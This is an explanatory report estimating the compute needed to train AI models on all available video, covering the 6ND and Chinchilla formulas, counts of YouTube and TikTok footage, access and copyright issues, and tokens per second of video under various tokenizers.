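# Compute cost as a limit on scaling AI training, and the cost of training on all available video

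## The question and the arithmetic of training cost

The cost of computation is one of several possible limits on the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Both changes increase the amount of arithmetic needed for training, and therefore the money spent on chips, buildings and electricity. Developers could reach a point where plenty of data remains but nobody can afford to train on it.

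Video is a useful test of that possibility. There is far more video than text, and processing it takes far more computation. A developer who runs short of text and turns to video may be limited by the cost of computation long before running out of video. Whether that happens depends on how much arithmetic a given body of data requires, which two short formulas can estimate.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

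A language model processes data as tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and a video token is a code that stands for a patch of the picture. A model's size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

A training run sets the values of the model's parameters. The computer feeds the model a stretch of data, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across all the training data.

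A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, so it measures an amount of work, whereas chip makers advertise a speed, in FLOP per second. The usual abbreviations for the two look almost the same, and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing hardware, has remarked on how often people use them interchangeably. Training compute is large enough that it is written in powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

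### Six operations per parameter per token

To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once for every token and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter per token, and it makes up the forward pass. In the backward pass the computer works out how to change the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the reason in an appendix: the computer must find how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the intermediate values inside the model, and each calculation is about as large as the forward pass. Two operations forward and four backward make six. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute,

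C = 6 × N × D, or C = 6ND.

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim lists 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The approximation dates from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), on methods for studying how models scale, derives the same factor of six from the same two passes, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 6ND for its own training runs. The approximation is also fairly accurate. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

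Compute rises only in proportion to model size, even though widening a network multiplies the connections between its units, because each connection is itself a parameter. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples both its parameters and its arithmetic, so the compute per parameter stays the same.

The 6ND formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its context (the stretch of data it can take in at once). Attention typically made up less than 10% of total compute for the models in the GPT-3 paper. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, its share stays small while the context is well below about twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values the model holds per token at each layer. For a model 8,192 values wide, that threshold is about 98,000 tokens. Long videos can exceed it, so 6ND is better treated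 as a minimum when the model has to take in long stretches of video at once.

The other exception lowers the cost. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should count only the active ones.

### The Chinchilla result

The formula 6ND gives the compute needed to train a model of a given size on a given amount of data, but the same compute could train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. Developers can use scaling laws to choose between these options. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next.

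The 2020 scaling paper led developers to favour larger models over more training data. For a tenfold increase in compute, it recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Over the next two years, developers trained most of the largest models on roughly 300 billion tokens each, whatever the model's size.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found that loss was clearly lowest at an intermediate size. Third, they fitted an equation to all the results. They concluded from all three methods that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion,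 so a model twice as large should be trained on about twice as many tokens.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" to how the earlier study scheduled its training runs. Training normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as it proceeds, on a schedule that suits the planned length of the run. The earlier study used one schedule length for all its models. Results taken partway through a long schedule are worse than those of a run planned to stop there, so the study underestimated how effective short runs on less data could be. This skewed its estimate of how data and model size should grow together. Most of its models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

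The DeepMind team then tested its conclusion at a larger scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four of 62 tasks.

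The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which Hoffmann and colleagues found to be an improvement in itself, and its much larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. But the gap was wide and consistent with the smaller experiments. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

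### Why attention moved to data

The equation that the DeepMind team fitted shows what each ingredient contributes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. With the published values (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), Gopher's penalty is about 0.05 for size and about 0.25 for data. Making Gopher larger could therefore lower its loss by at most about 0.05. The popular 2022 blog post "chinchilla's wild implications", by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, used these fitted values to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data for larger language models.

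Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, recovered much of the underlying data from the DeepMind paper's graphs and fitted the same equation again. They found that the original curve matched the data badly and that its stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of observations, when the DeepMind team probably had about 400. With the corrected values, Gopher's penalty for data falls to about 0.13, while its penalty for size remains about 0.05. Data is still the larger shortfall, but by much less than the original values implied. The corrected equation, unlike the original, also agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

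Expectations about model size also changed. According to *Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, trillion-parameter models had seemed imminent before Chinchilla, but afterwards the best models often had fewer parameters than those of earlier years. Anyone who still wanted a much larger model now had to find enough data to train it.

### Doubling the data quadruples the compute

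The rule of 20 makes it possible to estimate compute from data alone. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and substituting this into the first formula gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D².

Doubling the data therefore quadruples the compute, because the model also doubles in size and each parameter processes twice as many tokens. Ten times the data requires a hundred times the compute. The table compares this shortcut with projections from Hoffmann and colleagues.

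| Parameters | Tokens | Compute projected by Hoffmann and colleagues (FLOP) | 0.3D² (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 1.22 × 10²⁰ |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 6.75 × 10²³ |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 1.35 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 1.40 × 10²⁸ |

The shortcut is accurate to within about 20% throughout, which is close enough for estimates whose other inputs may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

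The bottom row is more uncertain than the top one. The largest model in the fitting experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP is more than 20,000 times the compute of Gopher or Chinchilla. The three methods' estimates also diverge at that scale. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, they are 216 trillion, 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion tokens, although the last figure comes from the equation that Besiroglu and colleagues found to be faulty. Applying the ratio of 20 to video is also an assumption, because the experiments used text and computer code.

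If the right ratio is higher than 20 tokens per parameter, a given amount of data needs a smaller model and so less compute. In general C = 6D²/r, where r is this ratio. The DeepMind team saw signs that the best model at very large budgets might be smaller than its main projections. A commenter on the forum post *On AI scaling* guessed, by rough extrapolation, that the ratio is about 700 tokens per active parameter for a very large mixture-of-experts model that reads its data many times. If r were 700, the constant 6/r would fall from 0.3 to below 0.01, cutting the compute for a given number of tokens by a factor of 35. At any fixed ratio, doubling the data still quadruples the compute.

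A developer can also keep the model the same size. With 100 billion parameters, C = 6 × 10¹¹ × D, so doubling the data only doubles the compute. The two approaches need the same compute at 2 trillion tokens. At 200 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal run needs 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the fixed-size run needs 1.2 × 10²⁶, a hundredth as much. The smaller model would have a higher loss, but the choice is realistic. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that developers who serve a model to many users usually do better to train a smaller one for longer than the compute-optimal rule suggests, because every later use of it takes less compute.

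### The question in 2022

In 2022 a participant in an online forum asked what it would cost to train a 10-trillion-parameter model according to the Chinchilla rule. He had heard several people call the prospect frightening and wanted to know how close it was.

One respondent compared the 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the DeepMind table with the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The larger run would need about 5,200 times as much compute. The respondent had estimated that PaLM's final training run cost $9 million to $17 million at cloud rental prices, so the larger run would cost $47 billion to $88 billion. PaLM trained for 64 days on more than 6,000 of Google's chips, so the larger run would take about 912 years on the same cluster.

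The cost of PaLM is the weakest input here. Heim also published an estimate of more than $11 million, which falls within the same range. But rental prices include the cloud company's profit, so *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, treats them as an upper bound on what a developer with its own hardware pays. The paper's method, based on hardware purchase prices, gave $3.27 million for Minerva, another Google model of 540 billion parameters. Multiplying that by 5,200 gives about $17 billion, which was still far beyond any training budget of the time.

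The run would take 912 years only because the cluster is much too small for the job. About 32 million of the same chips could in principle have done the work in 64 days, leaving aside whether anyone could buy, power and connect that many. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical run is about 650 times larger.

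A second respondent scaled up from Chinchilla's training cost. Ten trillion parameters is about 143 times Chinchilla's 70 billion, and the data must grow by the same factor, so training would take about 20,400 (143 × 143) times as much compute. With a guess of $1 million to $5 million for Chinchilla, the larger model should cost about $20 billion to $100 billion (the respondent gave a slightly higher upper end). The respondent thought the plan was unworkable for another reason, the lack of enough text.

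Others doubted that the price of this particular run mattered much. One predicted that by the time a model had the abilities people expected from the 10-trillion-parameter one, better algorithms and cheaper hardware would have cut its cost to a small multiple of GPT-3's. Another replied that more compute always improves the result, so developers would spend whatever their budget allowed on a better model instead of saving the difference. Both could be right, because the price of a given ability can fall while spending on the largest runs rises.

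In a related discussion, one commenter tried to count the data available for a model of 10 trillion parameters, which would need about 200 trillion tokens. He assumed that YouTube had received 500 hours of new video a minute for ten years and guessed that each second would yield 10 tokens. This gave about 90 trillion tokens, compared with perhaps 10 trillion for all books ever published. Published encodings of video range from about twice his guess of 10 tokens a second to thousands of times more. Elsewhere on the forum, a participant took some comfort from the replies about cost, which he took to mean that such a model would not be economical for at least ten years.

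Under the two formulas, the cost depends heavily on choices that the discussion left open. If YouTube amounted to 90 trillion tokens, a compute-optimal model for it would have 4.5 trillion parameters and need 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly $9 billion to $17 billion at the rental prices used for PaLM. A fixed-size model of 100 billion parameters would need 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $190 million to $370 million at the same prices. If each second of video became 100 tokens instead of 10, the fixed-size run would cost ten times as much and the compute-optimal run a hundred times as much.

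### Two separate questions

The forum discussions conflated two questions that need different evidence. One is whether cost will stop the growth of training runs in general. That depends on how fast budgets grow, how fast the price of a FLOP falls, and whether each larger model earns enough to pay for the next. Training runs can grow without video, since developers can also spend more compute on larger models or on repeated passes over the same text.

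The other question is whether training on all available video is infeasible. It concerns a particular body of data, and the answer depends on how many seconds of video exist, how many tokens represent each second, and how large a model is trained on them. A developer might never be able to afford training on every video at full detail, yet still build larger models for many years. It could equally be affordable to train a small model on a coarse version of all the video, even if spending on the largest runs stopped growing because the returns had disappointed investors.

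## How much video exists and who can use it

Any estimate of the cost of training on all video depends on how much video exists. Most of the evidence concerns YouTube, which first published a count of its videos in 2025, on its twentieth anniversary. By then, a group of researchers based mainly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had found a way to count them from outside the company.

### Counting videos by guessing addresses

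The web address of a YouTube video ends in a code of 11 characters. Each of the first ten can take 64 values and the last can take 16, which makes 2⁶⁴ possible codes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. YouTube appears to assign the codes at random. If so, the share of random guesses that land on a video equals the share of all codes in use, and

number of videos = hit rate × 2⁶⁴.

In *How big is YouTube?*, Zuckerman (2023) compares this to dialling random telephone numbers. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 people have numbers there.

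Almost no guessed code belongs to a video, so for the first count, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, used YouTube's search engine to test many codes with each query, which is possible because the search ignores capitalization. According to *How big is YouTube?*, each attempt covered roughly 32,000 codes, and about one attempt in 50,000 found a video. One video for every 1.6 billion codes implies about 11.5 billion videos. Both inputs are approximate, and the result falls between the group's published estimates of about 10 billion for the end of 2022 and 13.3 billion a year later.

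The group needed months of computing to find just over 10,000 videos. With a sample of that size, random error in the count is only about 1%, so the larger uncertainties come from other sources.

The first sample also let the group check a faster method from 2011. A search for the first few characters of a code returns up to 20 videos whose codes start with those characters followed by a dash. The two methods produced similar samples, and the faster one takes hours. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) uses the faster method for a public dashboard of YouTube statistics and describes a related procedure for TikTok. The first half of a TikTok code records when the user posted the video, to the second. The researchers pick a random second and try tens of thousands of possible endings, but collecting a sample this way still takes months.

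The YouTube counts leave out private videos and unlisted ones, which anyone with the link can watch but which do not appear in search results. YouTube therefore stores more video than the counts show, by an unknown amount.

### From videos to seconds

The total length of the stock is the number of videos multiplied by their mean length, which is much longer than the typical video. TechSpot reports that the typical video in mid-2024 lasted 64 seconds, whereas *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) gives a mean of 558 seconds. A minority of long videos accounts for the difference. In random samples from 2023 and 2024, 40% of English-language videos lasted a minute or less and 12% lasted more than 20 minutes, according to *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025).

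Zuckerman and McGrady estimate that YouTube had about 15 billion public videos in mid-2024. At 558 seconds each, that comes to 8.4 × 10¹² seconds, or more than 265,000 years.

A second estimate, from the market research firm Omdia, is that YouTube had 29 billion videos totaling 280,000 years of footage in December 2025 (Advanced Television, *Research: YouTube reaches 29bn videos*, 2026). That is 8.8 × 10¹² seconds, or an average of about 305 seconds per video.

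A third way to estimate the amount of video on YouTube is to use the upload rate. The forum commenter who tried to count YouTube's tokens assumed 500 hours of new video a minute, which is 9.5 × 10¹¹ seconds a year. The sampling data make this rate plausible. Zuckerman estimates that users posted more than 4 billion videos in 2023, so 500 hours a minute implies a mean length of a little under 240 seconds. In the four-language study, videos uploaded in 2023 had a mean length of 145 seconds in Hindi and between 373 and 460 seconds in English, Spanish and Russian, so the true rate may be somewhat above 500 hours a minute.

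| Route | Date | Videos | Mean length | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (Zuckerman and McGrady) | mid-2024 | 15 billion | 558 s | 8.4 × 10¹² s |
| Omdia | December 2025 | 29 billion | 305 s | 8.8 × 10¹² s |
| 500 hours a minute for ten years | – | – | – | 9.5 × 10¹² s |

### Why the total barely rose

The first two estimates are about eighteen months apart. Over that period the number of videos nearly doubled, but their total length rose by only about 5%. If both estimates are accurate, the 14 billion additional videos average 33 seconds each.

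Shorter videos explain part of it. Omdia says that Shorts, YouTube's format for brief clips, now make up more than 90% of new uploads, whereas in the 2023–24 samples they made up about a quarter of English and Spanish videos and 58% of Hindi ones. But the total depends more on the remaining uploads. If Shorts average 25 seconds, the rest would have to average about 105 seconds for the overall mean to be 33, which seems too short for a category that includes livestreams, lectures and podcasts. If the rest averaged ten minutes, the new videos would have added about 1.2 × 10¹² seconds, close to the total from eighteen months of uploads at 500 hours a minute.

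Long videos may also be getting shorter. Tubefilter's *Little Dot’s new data digs into YouTube viewer habits across video lengths* (2026) reports that the average length of YouTube's most popular videos fell from about 35 minutes in December 2024 to about 28 minutes in May 2025. That drop of a fifth is much too small to close the gap.

Deletions could account for some of the rest. Both totals cover only what remains on YouTube, and an uploader who deletes a few old livestreams removes many hours of footage but few videos. It is hard to know how common this is.

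The most likely remaining explanation is that the two estimates measure different things. The sampling group has published its procedure, but the press account of Omdia's figures doesn't describe a method. Omdia may include videos that the samples leave out, or may have taken its average length from a different set of videos. Omdia's count is high but not absurd. The day after YouTube announced "over 20 billion uploaded videos" in 2025, the sampling group reran its estimate and got 19.4 billion. Reaching 29 billion by December would have taken more than twice as many uploads as in all of 2023, although growth has been accelerating.

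A total of 10¹³ seconds, or about 317,000 years, fits all three estimates and allows for uploads since December 2025. The total could be larger, at 1.6 × 10¹³ seconds, if Omdia's count is right and the older mean video length of 558 seconds still holds. That larger total would raise the compute needed to train a fixed-size model by 60% and a compute-optimal one by a factor of about 2.6. Both increases are small compared with the uncertainty about how many tokens each second of video becomes. At an upload rate of 500 hours a minute, the total grows by about a tenth each year.

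### Video outside YouTube

TikTok is the only other large platform with a comparable sample. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues collected almost every post from one hour in April 2024 and from one minute of each hour of a day (*Just Another Hour on TikTok*, 2026; first released in 2025). They estimated that users made 269 million posts that day, with a mean length of about 20.5 seconds. At that rate, TikTok receives 2 × 10¹² seconds of video a year, about twice what YouTube receives at 500 hours a minute.

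Much of this footage soon becomes unreachable. Of about 12 million posts from the sampled hour, the researchers could reach about 5 million. If the same share remained reachable, five years of posting at the 2024 rate would leave about 4 × 10¹² seconds of video. This is probably an overestimate for the period up to 2024, because TikTok was smaller in earlier years.

For other kinds of video, rough arithmetic has to do:

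- If 100,000 channels were live at any moment on Twitch, a livestreaming site, they would broadcast about 3 × 10¹² seconds a year. Twitch keeps most recordings for only days or weeks, however.
- A billion phone owners with a little under three hours of video each would together hold as much as YouTube.
- About 317,000 surveillance cameras running for a year would record 10¹³ seconds. The world has many times that number of cameras, but their owners usually overwrite the footage, and a great deal of it shows a scene in which nothing happens.

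The total length of all video is therefore probably several times 10¹³ seconds. Most of the video beyond 10¹³ seconds is private or kept only briefly, and no developer could collect it without the cooperation of a very large number of owners. The video available for training is mainly what public platforms hold, and 10¹³ seconds is still a reasonable round estimate of its length, even with TikTok included.

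YouTube's share of video traffic is probably a poor basis for estimating how much video the world holds. The estimate would assume that a platform's share of traffic matches its share of content, so if YouTube carried a quarter of all video traffic, the world would hold four times as much video as YouTube does. Viewing within YouTube suggests that the two shares have little to do with each other. By Omdia's figures, the most-watched 1% of videos receive 91% of viewing time. Popular videos are longer than average, but if the top 1% average 28 minutes, they still make up only 3% to 6% of the footage.

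The mismatch between how much video is stored and how much is watched can be even greater across platforms. A film service with 10,000 titles of 90 minutes each would hold 5.4 × 10⁷ seconds of video, about five millionths of YouTube's stock, but could still carry a large share of traffic. A surveillance network could record more video than YouTube holds and have almost no viewers.

### What the stock contains

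The median YouTube video has 41 views, and 4% of videos have none. When the sampling group watched videos at random, it found condominium board meetings, classified advertisements, homework assignments and family birthdays. Many uploaders had evidently made their videos for a handful of people. TechSpot reports that only 38% of videos show signs of editing and that more than half have shaky camerawork.

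A developer who kept only videos with more than 10,000 views would give up roughly nine-tenths of the footage or more. About 4% of videos have that many views, or roughly 600 million of the 15 billion public videos in mid-2024. They would total about 3 × 10¹¹ seconds if they were of average length, or about 10¹² seconds if they were all as long as the most popular videos. Videos with few views may still be valuable for training, and experiments would be needed to measure the effect of filtering them out.

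Some of the stock is also duplicated. McGrady and his co-authors note that some channels re-upload other people's videos, and the same clip can appear on several platforms. The sampling studies rely mostly on metadata such as dates, lengths and view counts, which are a poor guide to how many videos are copies. There must be less than 10¹³ seconds of distinct footage, but how much less is unclear.

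AI-generated video is a growing part of the total. Steel and colleagues found that at least 0.5% of the TikTok posts in their sample were AI-generated. The figure dates from April 2024, before video generators became widely available. Omdia lists AI-generated content among the causes of YouTube's recent growth, although Advanced Television gives no figure for its share.

### Who can use it

Google owns YouTube, so it can read the videos from its own storage instead of downloading them from the public site. Daoud Jackson, an outside analyst at Omdia, says this content "forms the backbone of Google’s video training data for Gemini", Google's family of AI models. His statement does not establish how much of YouTube's video Google has used.

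YouTube's terms of service give YouTube a broad licence to what users upload and forbid everyone else to download videos or collect them automatically without permission. Copyright is a separate obstacle for other companies, since the rights to most videos belong to the people who made them.

American courts began to rule on AI training and copyright in 2025. In February, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about summaries of legal points, a federal judge in Delaware rejected the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Two rulings about books followed in the same week of June. *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a different judge ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had shown too little evidence of harm to the market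 for their books, but he warned that other plaintiffs might succeed. None of the three decisions binds other courts. If later judges apply the same reasoning to video, a developer's legal position may depend heavily on how it obtained its copies.

Several companies have reportedly used YouTube for training anyway. McGrady and his co-authors cite a *New York Times* report of April 2024 that both OpenAI and Google had turned to YouTube for text to train language models. OpenAI had built its speech-recognition software, Whisper, to transcribe YouTube videos in bulk. The transcripts left out the pictures, which make up most of the data in a video.

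In August 2024, the news site 404 Media published leaked internal messages about how Nvidia collected training data for Cosmos, a video model. According to Willison's (2024) summary of the report, Nvidia downloaded most of the data from YouTube with a free program, using a rotating set of internet addresses. It collected millions of videos, and possibly hundreds of millions. Staff were selective, and one update listed cinematic, drone and first-person footage as the priorities for the following week.

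According to the headline of the 404 Media report, Nvidia was copying "a human lifetime" of video a day, or 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds if a lifetime is 80 years. Users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 2.6 × 10⁹ seconds a day, so Nvidia would roughly have kept up with new uploads without ever reaching the older ones. Copying the 10¹³ seconds already on YouTube would take about eleven years at the same pace.

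Bulk downloading has probably become harder since then. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks IP addresses that send too many automated queries, which they attribute at least partly to companies collecting training data. YouTube has also changed how it delivers video, and common downloading tools no longer work reliably. These changes have interrupted the researchers' sampling, even though they download only audio and metadata.

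Developers other than Google can use much less than 10¹³ seconds of video. Two hundred million videos of average length, a number within the range reported for Nvidia, would be about 10¹¹ seconds, or 1% of the total. A company could get more by buying licences or spending more on downloading and storage, but it would need YouTube's permission, or a way around its defences, to get most of the rest.

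## How many tokens a second of video becomes

The formulas for training compute use tokens, so a cost estimate must first convert the 10¹³ seconds of public video into tokens. There is no standard rate for this conversion. Text is easy to convert because the common tokenizers produce similar counts from the same passage, but published figures for one second of video range from about 5 tokens for a transcript of the speech to about 125,000 for a system that generates realistic footage.

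### From frames to tokens

A video tokenizer turns frames into tokens. Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes one in enough detail to follow a clip through it. Ten seconds of video at 1,280 × 704 pixels and 24 frames a second, plus one opening frame, makes 241 frames. Each pixel has three colour values, so the clip contains about 650 million numbers.

1. The system chooses which frames to keep. A model that generates video has to produce smooth motion, so this one keeps all 241.
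2. A wavelet transform cuts the video into small patches, 4 × 4 pixels across and four frames deep, and rewrites each patch as averages and differences. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so most of the differences are close to zero and compress well.
3. A neural network called the encoder shrinks the result further, until one position stands for 8 × 8 pixels over eight frames. The opening frame gets a slice of its own and the other 240 frames become 30 slices. Each slice has 160 × 88 positions, so the 31 slices have 436,480 positions.
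4. The encoder describes each position with a short list of numbers. In the continuous version, the list is a vector of 16 numbers that can take any value, and the clip shrinks to about 7 million numbers. In the discrete version, the list has six numbers, and the encoder rounds three of them to one of eight levels and three to one of five. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 64,000 different codes, about as many as a text tokenizer has entries in its vocabulary.
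5. Before a model reads the continuous vectors, it merges each square of 2 × 2 positions into one token. The clip ends up as 109,120 tokens, or about 10,900 a second.

The choice between codes and vectors depends on the model. A language model picks each next token from a fixed list, so a video model of the same design needs discrete codes. Diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, work with continuous vectors. Nvidia built both kinds, and its next-token models use a stronger discrete compression, with one code for 16 × 16 pixels over eight frames. This also gives 109,120 tokens for the ten-second clip.

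Nvidia trained the encoder together with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the video from the tokens. Training penalises differences between the original and the copy, first in the pixels and later also in motion and sharpness. So the encoder learns to keep the information required to rebuild the video, including details that a description of the scene wouldn't need.

### Checking Nvidia's 9,000 trillion tokens

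Nvidia's announcement implies a much higher rate than 10,900 tokens a second. Liu's *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available* says the company trained the models on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of video. Twenty million hours is 7.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so the rate would be 125,000 tokens a second.

*NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai, gives a plausible reconstruction of Nvidia's count. It assumes full high-definition video (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) at 30 frames a second, with each block of 8 × 8 pixels over eight frames compressed into one position. Each eight-frame slice then has 240 × 135 = 32,400 positions. At 3.75 slices a second, that makes 121,500 positions a second and 8.75 × 10¹⁵ for the whole collection. If this is right, Nvidia counted every position in all its footage, before any merging.

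The models almost certainly did not train on that many tokens. According to the Cosmos paper, the 20 million hours was raw footage. Nvidia cut it into shots, removed clips with poor picture quality, little motion or too much added text, and discarded near-duplicates, which made up about 30% of the training data at that stage. About 100 million clips remained for the main stage of training. Each was at most 60 seconds long, so they total at most 1.7 million hours, or about 8% of the raw footage. At 10,900 tokens a second, one pass over them would take at most about 65 trillion tokens.

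The hardware supports the same conclusion. Nvidia trained all the Cosmos models in the paper on 10,000 of its H100 chips over three months. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision Nvidia used, so even at full speed the cluster could have performed only about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. By the 6ND formula, the smallest base model, with 4 billion parameters, would have needed 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one pass through 9,000 trillion tokens.

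The 125,000 figure is still a useful measure of how much output a tokenizer produces from high-definition video, but it is a poor guide to how many tokens developers have actually used per second.

### How far a tokenizer can compress

Nvidia tested how picture quality changes as the token count falls. The table covers one generation of its tokenizers and gives token rates, before any merging, for the frame size and frame rate of the ten-second clip. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the copy matches the original pixel by pixel, and it rises by 10 when the squared error falls to a tenth. Fréchet video distance compares the overall look and motion of the copies with those of the originals, and lower is better.

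| Version | Frames × pixels × pixels per position | Positions per second | PSNR | Fréchet video distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 4 × 8 × 8 | 84,480 | 35.5 | 6.9 |
| Continuous | 8 × 8 × 8 | 42,240 | 34.4 | 11.6 |
| Continuous | 8 × 16 × 16 | 10,560 | 31.6 | 43.1 |
| Discrete | 4 × 8 × 8 | 84,480 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Discrete | 8 × 8 × 8 | 42,240 | 31.0 | 43.9 |
| Discrete | 8 × 16 × 16 | 10,560 | 28.9 | 113.5 |

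Cutting the number of positions to an eighth roughly doubles the squared error but increases the Fréchet distance about sixfold. Nvidia found that its strongest discrete compression sometimes distorted the video, so it adapted a separate model with 7 billion parameters to repair the output. A developer can therefore save tokens by accepting a worse picture or by using more computation to repair it.

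Tokenizers have also improved. In the same tests, VideoGPT, a tokenizer from 2021, scored a PSNR of 33.7, while a later Cosmos tokenizer scored 35.7 with a quarter as many discrete codes. Nvidia ran the comparison itself, partly on its own benchmark, so an independent test might find a smaller gain.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a video generator can be trained with far fewer than 100,000 tokens per second of video. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports Nvidia's statement that it trained Cosmos 3 on 20 trillion tokens, taken from 400 million real and synthetic videos, nearly a billion images, and some sound, text and records of physical actions. That is at most 50,000 tokens per video, since some of the tokens came from other data. If the clips averaged ten seconds and each was used once in training, the rate would be no more than 5,000 tokens a second.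 The actual average length may differ, but the 20 trillion total is less than 1% of the 9,000 trillion tokens that Nvidia reported for the first Cosmos.

### What Gemini reads

A model that only has to answer questions about a video can skip most of its frames. Gemini takes one frame a second by default, according to Google's guide for developers. The blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes Google's documentation, which gives 258 tokens for each frame, 32 for each second of sound, and a total of about 300 a second once time markers are included. At that rate, a model that can take in a million tokens at once can fit about 55 minutes of video. Another page, *Calculating multimodal input tokens*, gives a fixed rate of 263 tokens a second.

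The ten-second clip would therefore become 2,580 picture tokens, compared with 109,120 for Cosmos. Google warns in its documentation that the model may miss details of fast action at one frame a second, and suggests slowing such clips down. A tennis serve takes about a second, so the model might receive only one frame of it.

Some settings use fewer tokens. According to the software company Fora Soft, Google's October 2026 guide gives 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 at any higher setting. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens per frame for one Gemini model. For two other models on that page, the context size and the maximum length of silent video imply 85 to 91 tokens a second.

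Some of the 2026 Gemini models can also select which parts of a video to process, using the transcript to jump to relevant moments and raising or lowering the frame rate. Google reports that this improves token efficiency by up to 88%, with somewhat better answers on long videos. If that means 88% fewer tokens, the rate falls from 258 to about 31 a second. But the method needs a user's question to determine which moments are relevant. Training on all video involves no such question, so it could not save tokens in the same way, although a developer could select moments to train on by some other rule.

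All these counts apply to customers' requests. Google may well use different rates in training.

### Estimates from information content

Forecasters who want to know how long training data will last have instead tried to estimate how much text would hold as much information as a second of video.

Epoch AI's central estimate of 22 tokens per second of video comes from an image encoder that Yu and colleagues published in 2024. By Epoch's account, the encoder describes a 256 × 256 pixel image with 32 tokens from a dictionary of 2¹¹ (2,048) entries. A choice among 2¹¹ entries carries 11 bits of information, whereas a text token from a typical dictionary of 2¹⁶ entries carries up to 16. The 32 image tokens are therefore equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch assumes that a second of video counts as one image.

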